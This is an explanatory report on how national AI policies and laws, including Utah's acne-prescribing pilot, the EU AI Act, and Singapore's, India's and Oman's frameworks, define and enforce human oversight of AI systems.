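# Human oversight requirements in national AI policies and the institutions that carry them out

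## What is human oversight of AI, and why do governments ask for it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system and has the power to question its output, override it or stop the system. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a scan exercises human oversight, and so does a bank employee who can release a payment that fraud-detection software has blocked. Many governments now ask for it in laws, strategies and guidelines, especially where a system's output affects someone's rights, money or safety. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an organisation has to assign people to the task, train them and give them time. Overseers also need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it, because people who have the responsibility without the control provide only an illusion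 of oversight.

Policy texts also use "oversight" to mean a public body checking the organisation that builds or uses the system, which is more clearly called supervision. For example, a hospital's doctors oversee its diagnostic software, and a health regulator supervises the hospital. When Paul Kimumwe of CIPESA, an African digital-rights organisation, writes that many "oversight bodies" lack resources and a clear mandate, he means regulators. A country can have oversight without supervision, or the reverse. Banks may be legally required to put a person in charge of every loan model, even though no regulator checks whether they do. A well-funded regulator may also inspect a company whose system runs with nobody watching it.

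Human oversight and supervision both take place in a pilot that began in the US state of Utah on October 5, 2026, in which a company called Nolla Health lets an AI write new prescriptions for acne. Nolla both develops the system (making it the "provider", in regulators' language) and uses it on patients (making it the "deployer"). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, which are human oversight. Nolla also sends monthly reports to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on matters such as patient numbers and outcomes, as the office's director explained in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, an article by the local broadcaster KSL. Those reports are part of supervision, although the article describes them as part of an "oversight" plan.

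### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three phrases describe how closely a person is involved in a system's decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes such people as supervisors who step in only when necessary. With a human in command, people decide whether, when and for what purpose to use the system.

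The labels have different meanings, as the Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es (2026) notes, but authors use them inconsistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial. Under the definitions above, that researcher is in the loop. The European Union (EU) expert group that popularised the three terms in 2019 defined a human in the loop as having the "capability" to intervene in every decision cycle, as quoted on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*. This is a much weaker requirement than having to approve each decision. A policy that requires a human in the loop without defining the phrase could mean that a person must approve each decision or only that a person must be able to intervene.

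The human oversight arrangement in Nolla's pilot changes as the pilot grows. The table follows the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | In the loop |
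| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription, at least weekly | On the loop |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | On the loop, at a greater distance |

The second stage only roughly fits "on the loop" because a patient may have used a cream for several days before a physician reads the case. The physician can change the treatment but cannot stop it from starting.

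Human in command applies throughout, mostly through decisions people made before the first patient used the app. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may treat only low-acuity acne in adults, and only with approved creams and gels. It may not order oral medicines, and it must block or hand over severe cases and pregnant patients. After a critical failure or a severe adverse event, Nolla must go back to having physicians review every prescription.

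The EU expert group conceded that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Review takes time, and Kandikatla and Radeljić note that in a medical emergency the delay can itself do harm. They would put a person in the loop for high- and medium-risk uses and on the loop for low-risk ones. Utah's office is similarly less willing to test a system when a wrong answer would be more serious and harder to undo.

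### What oversight is for

Governments want human oversight for at least four reasons: to catch errors, to protect people's dignity, to keep someone accountable, and to give people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. An arrangement that serves one of these purposes may not serve another.

Catching errors is the most familiar purpose of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding version is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the person must notice a bad output that the system presents as a good one. The hardest is synergy, in which a person and a machine do better together than either does alone.

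On this measure, the first stage in Utah is strong as designed, since two physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. The third stage protects individual patients much less, because a faulty prescription that causes no obvious side effect has a one-in-ten chance of being sampled. If the AI wrote ten of them in a month, there is about a 65% chance that a physician would see at least one. Sampling can therefore reveal a fault in the system, which the company can then repair, but most of the affected patients get no help at the time.

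The consumer group Public Citizen objected to Utah's approach before the acne pilot began. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned of designs in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state responds that companies must meet conditions before each new step. Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written state approval before it can move on. These conditions are meaningful, but small numbers limit what they can establish. Having no serious adverse events in 100 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate of serious harm of up to about 3%. That is probably tolerable for acne creams, because serious harm is unlikely to begin with, but the same record would be weak evidence of safety for a riskier drug.

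Dignity is a different reason for oversight because it does not depend on the error rate. On this view, a person who faces a serious decision should have their case considered by someone who can understand their circumstances, which even a perfectly accurate machine would not provide. Kandikatla and Radeljić list dignity among the things that algorithms may not fully capture in medicine and criminal justice. If they are right, reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards does nothing for the people outside the sample. This objection is weaker in Utah, where adults choose the app and give informed consent, than it would be if a ministry's software had refused someone's benefit claim.

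Accountability requires an identifiable person or organisation to answer for the result. Utah's rules on this are fairly strict. Every prescription goes out under a named physician's licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. It is less certain how courts would treat these rules. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, discussed an earlier Utah pilot, for prescription renewals. She said it was unclear whether the company behind the AI would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally bears, and that the courts had not worked it out, "mostly because they have not been asked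 to yet."

Holding a named person responsible can also make matters worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite the concern that clinicians in the loop can end up in this position when they cannot see how the AI reached its output. In the third stage of the Utah pilot, most prescriptions will carry the licence of a physician who is legally accountable for them but may never have read them, and so had no chance to catch an error.

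The remaining purpose of oversight is to let people appeal. Nolla's patients can ask for a free consultation with a licensed physician at any hour, without giving a reason, even after routine review becomes less frequent. This helps only those who suspect that something is wrong, and a patient given the wrong cream may conclude that acne is stubborn. Review alone doesn't provide appeal either, since two anonymous reviewers could catch nearly every mistake and still leave the patient with nobody to call or blame. In some countries people have a legal right to contest automated decisions, which makes appeal more secure than if it depended on a company's customer service.

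### How the idea entered national policy

The earliest reasons for requiring human oversight were to protect people's dignity and their ability to appeal. France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and barred public authorities and private bodies from relying on such a profile alone. In 1995 an EU directive required every member state to give people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Both laws were binding, and neither mentioned AI. They protected the people affected by decisions but didn't specify how anyone should oversee a system from day to day.

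An independent expert group set up by the European Commission published its ethics guidelines on April 8, 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page lists human agency and oversight among seven requirements, and gives human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as ways to provide that oversight. The guidelines are not binding, and they are aimed more at organisations that build and use AI than at states. In 2024, the EU's AI Act made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty.

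Governments took up the idea in May 2019 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) originally called for a "capacity for human determination". A 2024 revision changed this to a "capacity for human agency and oversight" and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. States that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment, with no legal force, to promote these principles and reflect them in national policy. Each safeguard also comes with a qualifier such as "appropriate to the context". By the time of the revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

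The 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, had a much wider reach because all 193 member states adopted it. Under it, states should ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or legal entity, and as a rule they should not cede life-and-death decisions to machines. The text is not binding either. It also defines "human oversight" more broadly, to include oversight by the public as well as by individuals. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) criticize the EU, OECD and UNESCO texts for stressing human oversight without treating it as an ability that people must first acquire.

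The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, went further by creating a treaty that binds the states that ratify it and is open to countries outside Europe. Its ministers agreed in May 2019 to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, and in May 2024 they adopted the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that ratify it must have "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements, suited to the context and the risk, and must set up or designate bodies to oversee compliance with the treaty. The treaty uses the word "oversight" for both the first duty, which can include human oversight, and the second, which is supervision. States keep considerable discretion over how to apply the treaty to private companies.

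In July 2024 the African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy, which guides member states without binding them. Kimumwe says it emphasizes robust governance based on ethical principles, democratic values, human rights and the rule of law. A treaty would have taken longer. The African Union's 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data protection took almost nine years to enter into force, and Kimumwe counts only 16 ratifications, compared with 40 African countries that have their own data protection laws.

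### Strategies, guidelines, decrees and statutes

Since most of these international texts are not binding, the force of an oversight clause depends largely on the kind of national document that contains it. A strategy is a government's plan, and it may promise that people will keep control of AI, but citizens can seldom enforce that promise in court. A guideline is advice, usually from a ministry or a regulator. Lawyers call both soft law because nobody can be penalised merely for ignoring them, although a guideline may influence how a regulator interprets a binding rule.

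A statute is a law that the legislature passes. It can create duties, penalties and a public body to enforce them. A decree is a binding order from a president, cabinet or minister, normally issued under a power granted by the constitution or an earlier law. Because the executive issues it, a decree is quicker to adopt than a statute and usually quicker to withdraw. Decrees often supply the detail for statutes.

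Utah's pilot shows how these levels work together. A statute created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and lets it relax an existing rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field consents. The relief lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. Only the legislature, or the responsible agency through its own rulemaking, can change the rule for everyone. The physician reviews are conditions of Nolla's agreement, so if the company skips them, the state can end the pilot and the ordinary licensing rules would apply again.

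## What do policy texts require when they say "human oversight"?

The phrase "human oversight" covers at least six kinds of commitment, and some of them don't require anyone to watch an AI system. Two governments can therefore promise human oversight in documents of equal legal standing and still commit themselves to very different things.

The loosest provisions only state a value. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), guidance for companies from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), includes the principle that "AI solutions should be human-centric". A company can endorse that without changing anything it does. Provisions that encourage a practice are more specific because they describe conduct. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC advises that "it would be prudent" to let a person take control, but a company that decides otherwise breaks no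 rule.

A ban on solely automated decisions, such as the one in France's 1978 data protection law, doesn't specify what the person involved in the decision must check, so an organisation may try to comply by having someone sign off at the end.

Other commitments concern the system and its staffing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. A provider could do this well and then sell the system to a hospital where nobody looks at the screen. A duty to appoint an overseer deals with that problem, because the deployer must put someone in front of the screen. Oman's AI policy comes close to such a duty. According to Ali's *Oman* (2025), a summary by a lawyer in Muscat, organisations that use AI must have "human supervision and control over sensitive and impactful decisions". (The "supervision" here is human oversight, since the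 organisation's own people carry it out.)

Finally, a government may give people a right to human review, which helps only those who invoke it. A policy may also call something a right without making it enforceable. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights listed access to a human alternative among its principles, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) classifies the whole document as nonbinding.

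A lender could meet any one of these commitments and fail the others. Its loan software might have a working override button that no employee is assigned to use, and an applicant who asks for human review might reach an employee who has no access to it.

### Telling a strong requirement from an emerging one

A strong requirement is a binding oversight duty with a named duty-holder, defined powers for the overseer and a working enforcer. An emerging requirement is an oversight commitment that a government has stated in policy but that lacks one or more of those elements. Neither label is a legal term. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body whose members include Oman, Nigeria and Pakistan, sorts its members by their progress on a national AI strategy. It also reports that their frameworks widely acknowledge principles such as human oversight, but that implementation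 and enforcement vary. The two labels help to show that variation, and seven questions help to apply them.

- Is it binding, or only soft law?
- What triggers it? South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, identifies "high-impact" AI by its sector, its use and the risk to life, safety or fundamental rights. If a text refers only to "important decisions", each organisation can decide for itself which ones count.
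- Who holds the duty? The sentence "AI must remain under human control" binds nobody in particular. A regulator needs to know whether to go to the provider, the deployer or a named official.
- What may the overseer do? Someone who receives a copy of each decision but can't change or stop anything is only an observer.
- What competence must the overseer have? This includes training, and also the information and time needed to disagree with the system.
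- What record proves that the oversight took place? Without one, a regulator has no way to distinguish a careful review from a click.
- What happens on breach? A text can be binding and still have no penalty. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government can request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose noncompliance, but Prabhakar and colleagues found no fines or criminal penalties for private companies.

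The label depends on the answers about binding force, duty-holder, powers and breach. The other answers affect how much a strong requirement achieves in practice. For instance, a requirement with a very narrow trigger may apply to almost no decisions.

Reading a policy text can establish that an oversight requirement is emerging, but not that it is strong, because strength depends on whether an institution enforces the requirement in practice. A statute that names a regulator may be worded the same way whether that regulator has no staff or hundreds.

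### A scoring scheme for policy texts

In August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues published a scoring scheme based on this sort of reading, designed to compare China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. An evaluator first sets a cutoff date and lists every relevant official document, so that nobody can judge a country only by its most favorable law. The evaluator then gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of 25 criteria, citing the provision behind each score.

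One of the criteria is human oversight, which has four parts. The table condenses the lowest, middle and highest descriptions (the "anchors") for each.

| What the evaluator looks for | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human in the loop | No requirement for human oversight | Required for some critical decisions | Required for all critical decisions in high-risk applications |
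| Meaningful human control | No definition | Some aspects covered | A comprehensive framework, including override and intervention |
| Oversight of autonomous systems | Not considered | Some guidelines | A comprehensive framework, including monitoring, auditing and accountability |
| Override and deactivation | No mention | Mechanisms for some critical scenarios | Accessible, well-documented mechanisms for all relevant scenarios |

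On the first row, a score of 2 means that a government encourages human oversight without mandating it, and a 4 means that it requires a human in the loop for most critical decisions. The evaluator picks the highest anchor whose whole description fits the evidence, and gives a 1 only when a defined search of the documents supports the conclusion that a provision is absent. If the search is inconclusive, perhaps because a ministry hasn't published an implementing rule, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" and excludes it from the average.

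Prabhakar and colleagues warn that the scheme covers what governments provide on paper and "does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes". They have not yet published an oversight score for any country, and they leave scoring complete sets of national documents to future work. Their only worked examples are for legal force, on which the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 and Singapore's Model Framework a 2. No one has yet tested how often two evaluators would agree.

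The overall score would also be a poor guide to oversight. Oversight makes up 4% of the total because it is one of five equally weighted criteria in one of five equally weighted categories. A country that went from the lowest anchor to the highest on all four parts of the oversight criterion would raise its overall score by 0.16 points. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to begin with the results for each category.

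The anchors also have weaknesses. None of the four mentions the overseer's training. A government scores higher on the first row by requiring human approval for a greater number of critical decisions, although the EU's expert group had conceded that such intervention is often neither possible nor desirable. That row also combines the detail of a commitment with its legal force, which Prabhakar and colleagues want to keep separate. Voluntary guidance can't score above 2 on this row, however precisely it describes who should approve what.

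### Singapore's voluntary guidance

Singapore's PDPC describes its AI framework as "living and voluntary" and addresses it to organisations that deploy AI at scale. The framework expressly excludes organisations that only update off-the-shelf software that now includes AI.

PDPC's framework distinguishes three arrangements. It defines a human in the loop strictly: "Decisions cannot be exercised without affirmative actions by the human". This commitment is much clearer than the EU expert group's "capability" to intervene. PDPC usually calls a human on the loop a human "over the loop". The framework also allows for a human out of the loop, where the system acts and humans cannot override it.

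To choose among them, an organisation places its system on a grid by the severity and probability of possible harm. PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop. It should review that choice regularly.

This is an easy case, and PDPC doesn't assign an arrangement to the other parts of the grid. A hospital whose diagnostic software makes rare but grave errors would fall under "high severity, low probability" and get no instruction about what to do next. Each organisation also defines "harm" for itself and weighs the risks against its own commercial objectives. PDPC suggests further factors, including whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. It notes that keeping a human in the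 loop would not be feasible in high-speed financial trading. That is true, but feasibility is an odd reason for less oversight when a fast system can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts.

The framework is more specific about staff. People responsible for AI governance should know their roles, be properly trained and have the resources they need. Those who work directly with a model may need to learn to interpret its output and detect bias, while a salesperson who uses an AI product should at least know when to call an expert. PDPC also recommends that organisations assess risks and review the assessment regularly, partly so that they can answer challenges from individuals and regulators. A companion guide from PDPC helps organisations check their own processes for gaps, but doesn't involve an outside check.

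Suade Labs, one of the companies PDPC uses as an illustration, sells software that helps banks comply with financial regulation. It keeps a human in the loop when customers use the results, because interpreting them takes expertise and a mistake could be expensive. For tuning the model, it has a human on the loop. The right arrangement depends on the decision, so a policy that required "a human in the loop" for the whole company would not account for this difference.

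### Approval checkpoints for AI agents

The 2020 framework mostly concerns systems that produce a prediction or recommendation. An AI agent plans and takes several actions in a row, such as searching a database, changing a record and making a payment, so it could finish before anyone reviews the result. Singapore published a separate framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) concedes in the revised version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale".

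IMDA's alternative is to concentrate human attention on a few checkpoints. It advises organisations to require approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a request for approval, for instance when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

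IMDA says an approval request should be short and make the risk clear, because a reviewer may struggle to decipher pages of raw logs. For a complicated task, the reviewer may do better to edit the agent's plan than to accept or reject it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can ask for a written justification.

These details address automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, and the May revision added monitoring of override rates and response times. If a reviewer approves 500 requests in a row at two seconds each, the organisation has a reason to investigate, though the agent may have been right every time. An organisation that doesn't record these figures could miss the pattern.

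IMDA insists that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. But it also advises tying each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department" for accountability. Under the first option, someone tracing an error might initially reach only another piece of software.

This guidance is voluntary, though it is easy to mistake for law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry's launch statement, refers to "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". Each organisation sets that requirement itself, and no law obliges it to set up any checkpoints. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists Singapore's frameworks for predictive, generative and agentic AI as voluntary.

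### India and Oman

India's technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They are also voluntary but, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe them, they are mostly about institutions. They set principles for trustworthy and "people-centered" governance, and propose a coordinating group, a technical policy committee, an AI safety institute and an incident database. Existing laws and sector regulators remain the basis for governing AI, and many recommendations depend on later work by those regulators. Most of this concerns supervision. Prabhakar and colleagues mention no duty to appoint an overseer and no powers for one. The guidelines could still contain such provisions, and under the scoring scheme a missing mention in a secondary description wouldn't justify a 1.

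India has a binding data protection law, whose main duties take effect in phases. Prabhakar and colleagues list rights under it to information, correction, erasure and grievance redress. The list does not include a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, although a complaint might sometimes lead to the same result.

Oman takes nearly the opposite approach to Singapore. In April 2025, its transport, communications and information technology ministry introduced a policy that, according to Ali, is mandatory for every public or private body that develops, uses or operates AI systems. Organisations must keep sensitive decisions under human control and be able to interpret and trace the results. People are entitled to have a human step in when a sensitive decision directly affects their safety, rights or life. Organisations must also record problems and corrective action, and sector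 regulators can demand documents to check compliance. Ali doesn't identify a specific penalty or any standard of training for the person in control.

The table puts the seven questions to all three countries. The answers for India follow Prabhakar and colleagues, and those for Oman follow Ali.

| Question | Singapore (2020 and 2026) | India (2025) | Oman (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | No | Yes, as a mandatory ministry policy |
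| What triggers it? | The organisation's own view of severity and probability; for agents, high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Left to later, sector-specific work | "Sensitive and impactful" decisions |
| Who holds the duty? | Nobody, though the advice suggests roles for managers, technical teams and users | Nobody yet | Any organisation that develops, uses or operates an AI system |
| What may the overseer do? | Approve, reject, edit the plan, take control or shut down | None mentioned | "Control" decisions, with no list of powers |
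| What competence? | Training to interpret output and detect bias | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| What record? | Risk assessments, logs, override rates and response times | Incident reports | Problems and corrective action, available to regulators |
| What happens on breach? | Nothing under the frameworks themselves | Nothing under the guidelines themselves | Regulators can check compliance; no specific penalty mentioned |

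All three requirements are emerging. Oman's is the closest to strong because it specifies who must comply and has a body that can ask questions. However, an organisation could arguably comply by assigning an untrained employee who never disagrees with the software. Singapore's guidance would rule out such an employee, but companies don't have to follow it.

Detailed guidance can score higher on oversight than a binding statute. Suppose a statute's only sentence on oversight required a human in the loop for every critical decision in high-risk applications. On the anchors above, it would score 5 for the human in the loop and 1 for each of the other three parts, an average of 2. Singapore's guidance would score 2 for the human in the loop, but could plausibly score 4 for meaningful control, 4 for autonomous systems and 3 for override, an average of 3.25. These scores are illustrative, and an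 evaluator might well dispute them. But even with a point off each of the last three, Singapore's guidance would average 2.5, which is still higher than the statute, though it would have less legal force.

Whether the voluntary text protects people better depends on how many organisations follow it. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underrate soft law that strongly shapes conduct and overrate a well-drafted law that nobody enforces. The two approaches can also influence each other. The Digital Cooperation Organization observes that countries with stricter regulation often build it on principles from softer regimes. Oman could do this because its sector regulators may already add their own rules with the ministry's permission. A health or banking regulator there could define "control" as named checkpoints, trained reviewers and a log of overrides, much as Singapore's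 guidance describes them, but it would still have to decide what happens to an organisation that ignores the rules.

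## What must organisations do under binding AI laws?

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed binding model of human oversight. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must find, train and support those people. A company that breaches either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

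### What providers must build

Article 14 contains the provider's part. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system and its interface so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
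- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each output, so Article 14 generally requires no more than a human on the loop. Article 14 also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" to the system's risks, autonomy and context. That qualifier is reasonable, because a stop button must work differently on a surgical robot, which must not freeze during an incision, than on software that sorts job applications. But it also lets a provider argue that its product needs less oversight.

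The clause on automation bias requires the provider only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. An on-screen warning might satisfy that requirement even if it doesn't change what anyone does.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list. If a stadium's system identifies a visitor as a banned fan, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider the requirement disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in those settings, since it may lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

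The provider can meet Article 14 by building a safeguard into the product, by specifying one for the deployer to carry out, or both. A safeguard left to the deployer exists only as an instruction, which makes Article 13 important. It requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

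### What deployers must supply

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

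The word "authority" rules out a common arrangement in which a junior employee can see the output but needs a manager's permission to depart from it. Article 26 doesn't define "support", which could plausibly include time, access to the applicant's or patient's file, and protection from managers who object to delays. The deployer also remains free to organise its own staff and resources.

Two other articles support these duties, and the EU softened or simplified both in July 2026. Article 4 covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, and applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including low-risk ones. Originally they had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires them only to "take measures to support" its development, without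 guaranteeing that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason was the burden on smaller companies. The amendment did not change Article 26, so the person assigned to oversee a high-risk system must still be competent, while only the looser duty covers colleagues who merely use the system.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Law firm Taylor Wessing's guide, *Obligations on deployers*, says the assessment must describe human oversight measures. RGPD's *Article 27* limits the duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain systems, such as those for credit scoring and for pricing life or health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. An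 ordinary private employer falls outside these groups. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template.

### One hiring tool, from developer to overseer

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A supermarket chain buys it to fill 40 warehouse jobs, which attract 2,000 applicants. The head of personnel assigns a recruiter called Elena to oversee the tool. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI.

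A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by showing that its tool does only a narrow or preparatory task. It must document that assessment and register the tool in an EU database. The software company cannot use this exemption because its tool profiles individuals, and listed systems that do so always count as high-risk.

The table lists the main documents that the two companies produce.

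| Step | Who acts | Documents | What they contain about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Software company | Risk-management records and technical documentation | Which errors the company expects, and how a person could catch them |
| Before sale | Software company | Declaration of conformity and an entry in the EU database | The company's formal statement that the tool meets the requirements |
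| Sale | Software company | Instructions for use | What Elena can see and change, and which checks the chain must carry out itself |
| Set-up | Supermarket chain | Record of Elena's appointment and training; notice to workers' representatives and affected workers; data protection impact assessment where required | Who oversees the tool and with what authority |
| Use | Supermarket chain | System logs; notice to applicants that the chain is using high-risk AI | What the tool did, and perhaps what Elena did about it |
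| A problem | Supermarket chain, then software company | Reports to the provider and the authorities; the provider's corrective action | What went wrong and whether the chain suspended the tool |

The software company checks its own hiring tool before sale, with no outside inspection, because among the listed high-risk uses only biometric systems can require an independent assessor. The record of Elena's appointment is also less certain than the table suggests, since Article 26 requires the chain to assign someone but doesn't prescribe a document to prove it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart would show Elena's job, but not whether she has had training on this tool or may overrule it.

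Both companies can fail to take responsibility for oversight at several points. For example, the software company might write in its instructions that "a trained recruiter should review rejected applicants" and count this as one of its oversight measures. If the chain treats the sentence as boilerplate, each company can believe that the other has arranged the review. The chain is legally responsible for the omission because it must follow the instructions, but a regulator could still ask the software company why it relied on a sentence when it could have built a review screen.

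The chain's own settings might cause a different problem if they connect the tool to an older recruitment system that automatically rejects anyone who scores below 50. The override button would still work, but Elena would never see the applicants who most need it. The software company may not know about the connection, and the chain may not realise that it has turned an advisory tool into one that makes decisions. This could also bring in the separate data protection rules on solely automated decisions.

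It is even harder to assign responsibility for errors that appear only as a pattern. If the tool marks down applicants who took time off to care for children, Elena may see a few dozen such cases and find each score defensible. The software company could find the pattern across all its customers, but only if they send it data on what happened. Article 26 requires deployers to pass on information "where relevant", and a chain that hasn't noticed the pattern will probably think it has nothing relevant to send.

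The gap is worst if the supermarket chain skips the specialist tool and has a general-purpose chatbot rank the CVs. Under Article 25, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The supermarket would then have to meet all the design duties in Article 14 for software it didn't write. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily add that sentence to its terms of use, and the supermarket would then have to meet its duties without that information or access.

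### Can a company comply on paper?

A provider can supply a well-designed override to a customer that has nobody able to use it. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that the law requires a competent overseer but "Nobody says who exactly the person is." She adds that many companies dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI, and that some have since hired them back as contractors to watch the software that replaced them.

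Under Article 26 of the Act, the deployer must put someone suitable in charge of oversight and can be fined for not doing so, even if the provider designed the system well. McClune's complaint is therefore somewhat unfair on the question of who the overseer is. The Act leaves that choice to the deployer because no legislator could name the right person in every supermarket and hospital, but it sets out what that person needs.

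The complaint is more persuasive on how much oversight is enough. Spending three minutes on each of the 2,000 applications would take Elena 100 hours. If her manager gives her one eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each. Article 26 sets no minimum review time, no ratio of overseers to decisions and no target for the errors overseers should catch. A regulator could argue that 14 seconds isn't "necessary support". The chain could answer that she was only meant to check a sample and the borderline scores, which might be a sensible plan.

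Compliance with these requirements is difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective, because that depends on factors such as whether overseers understand the system and stay aware of their own over-reliance on it. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but to learn whether an overseer would press it, the inspector would have to watch them work, give them test cases with known errors, or at least examine how often they disagree with the tool. The Act doesn't routinely require any of these checks. Singapore's voluntary guidance on AI agents is more practical here than the binding law because it recommends monitoring override rates and response times.

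### The EU's timetable

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and some articles published that year still give this date. Regulation 2026/1744, dated July 8, 2026, postponed the rules and entered into force on July 27. The stated reasons were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

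| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2, 2025 | Already applies, with the softer wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Oversight of listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
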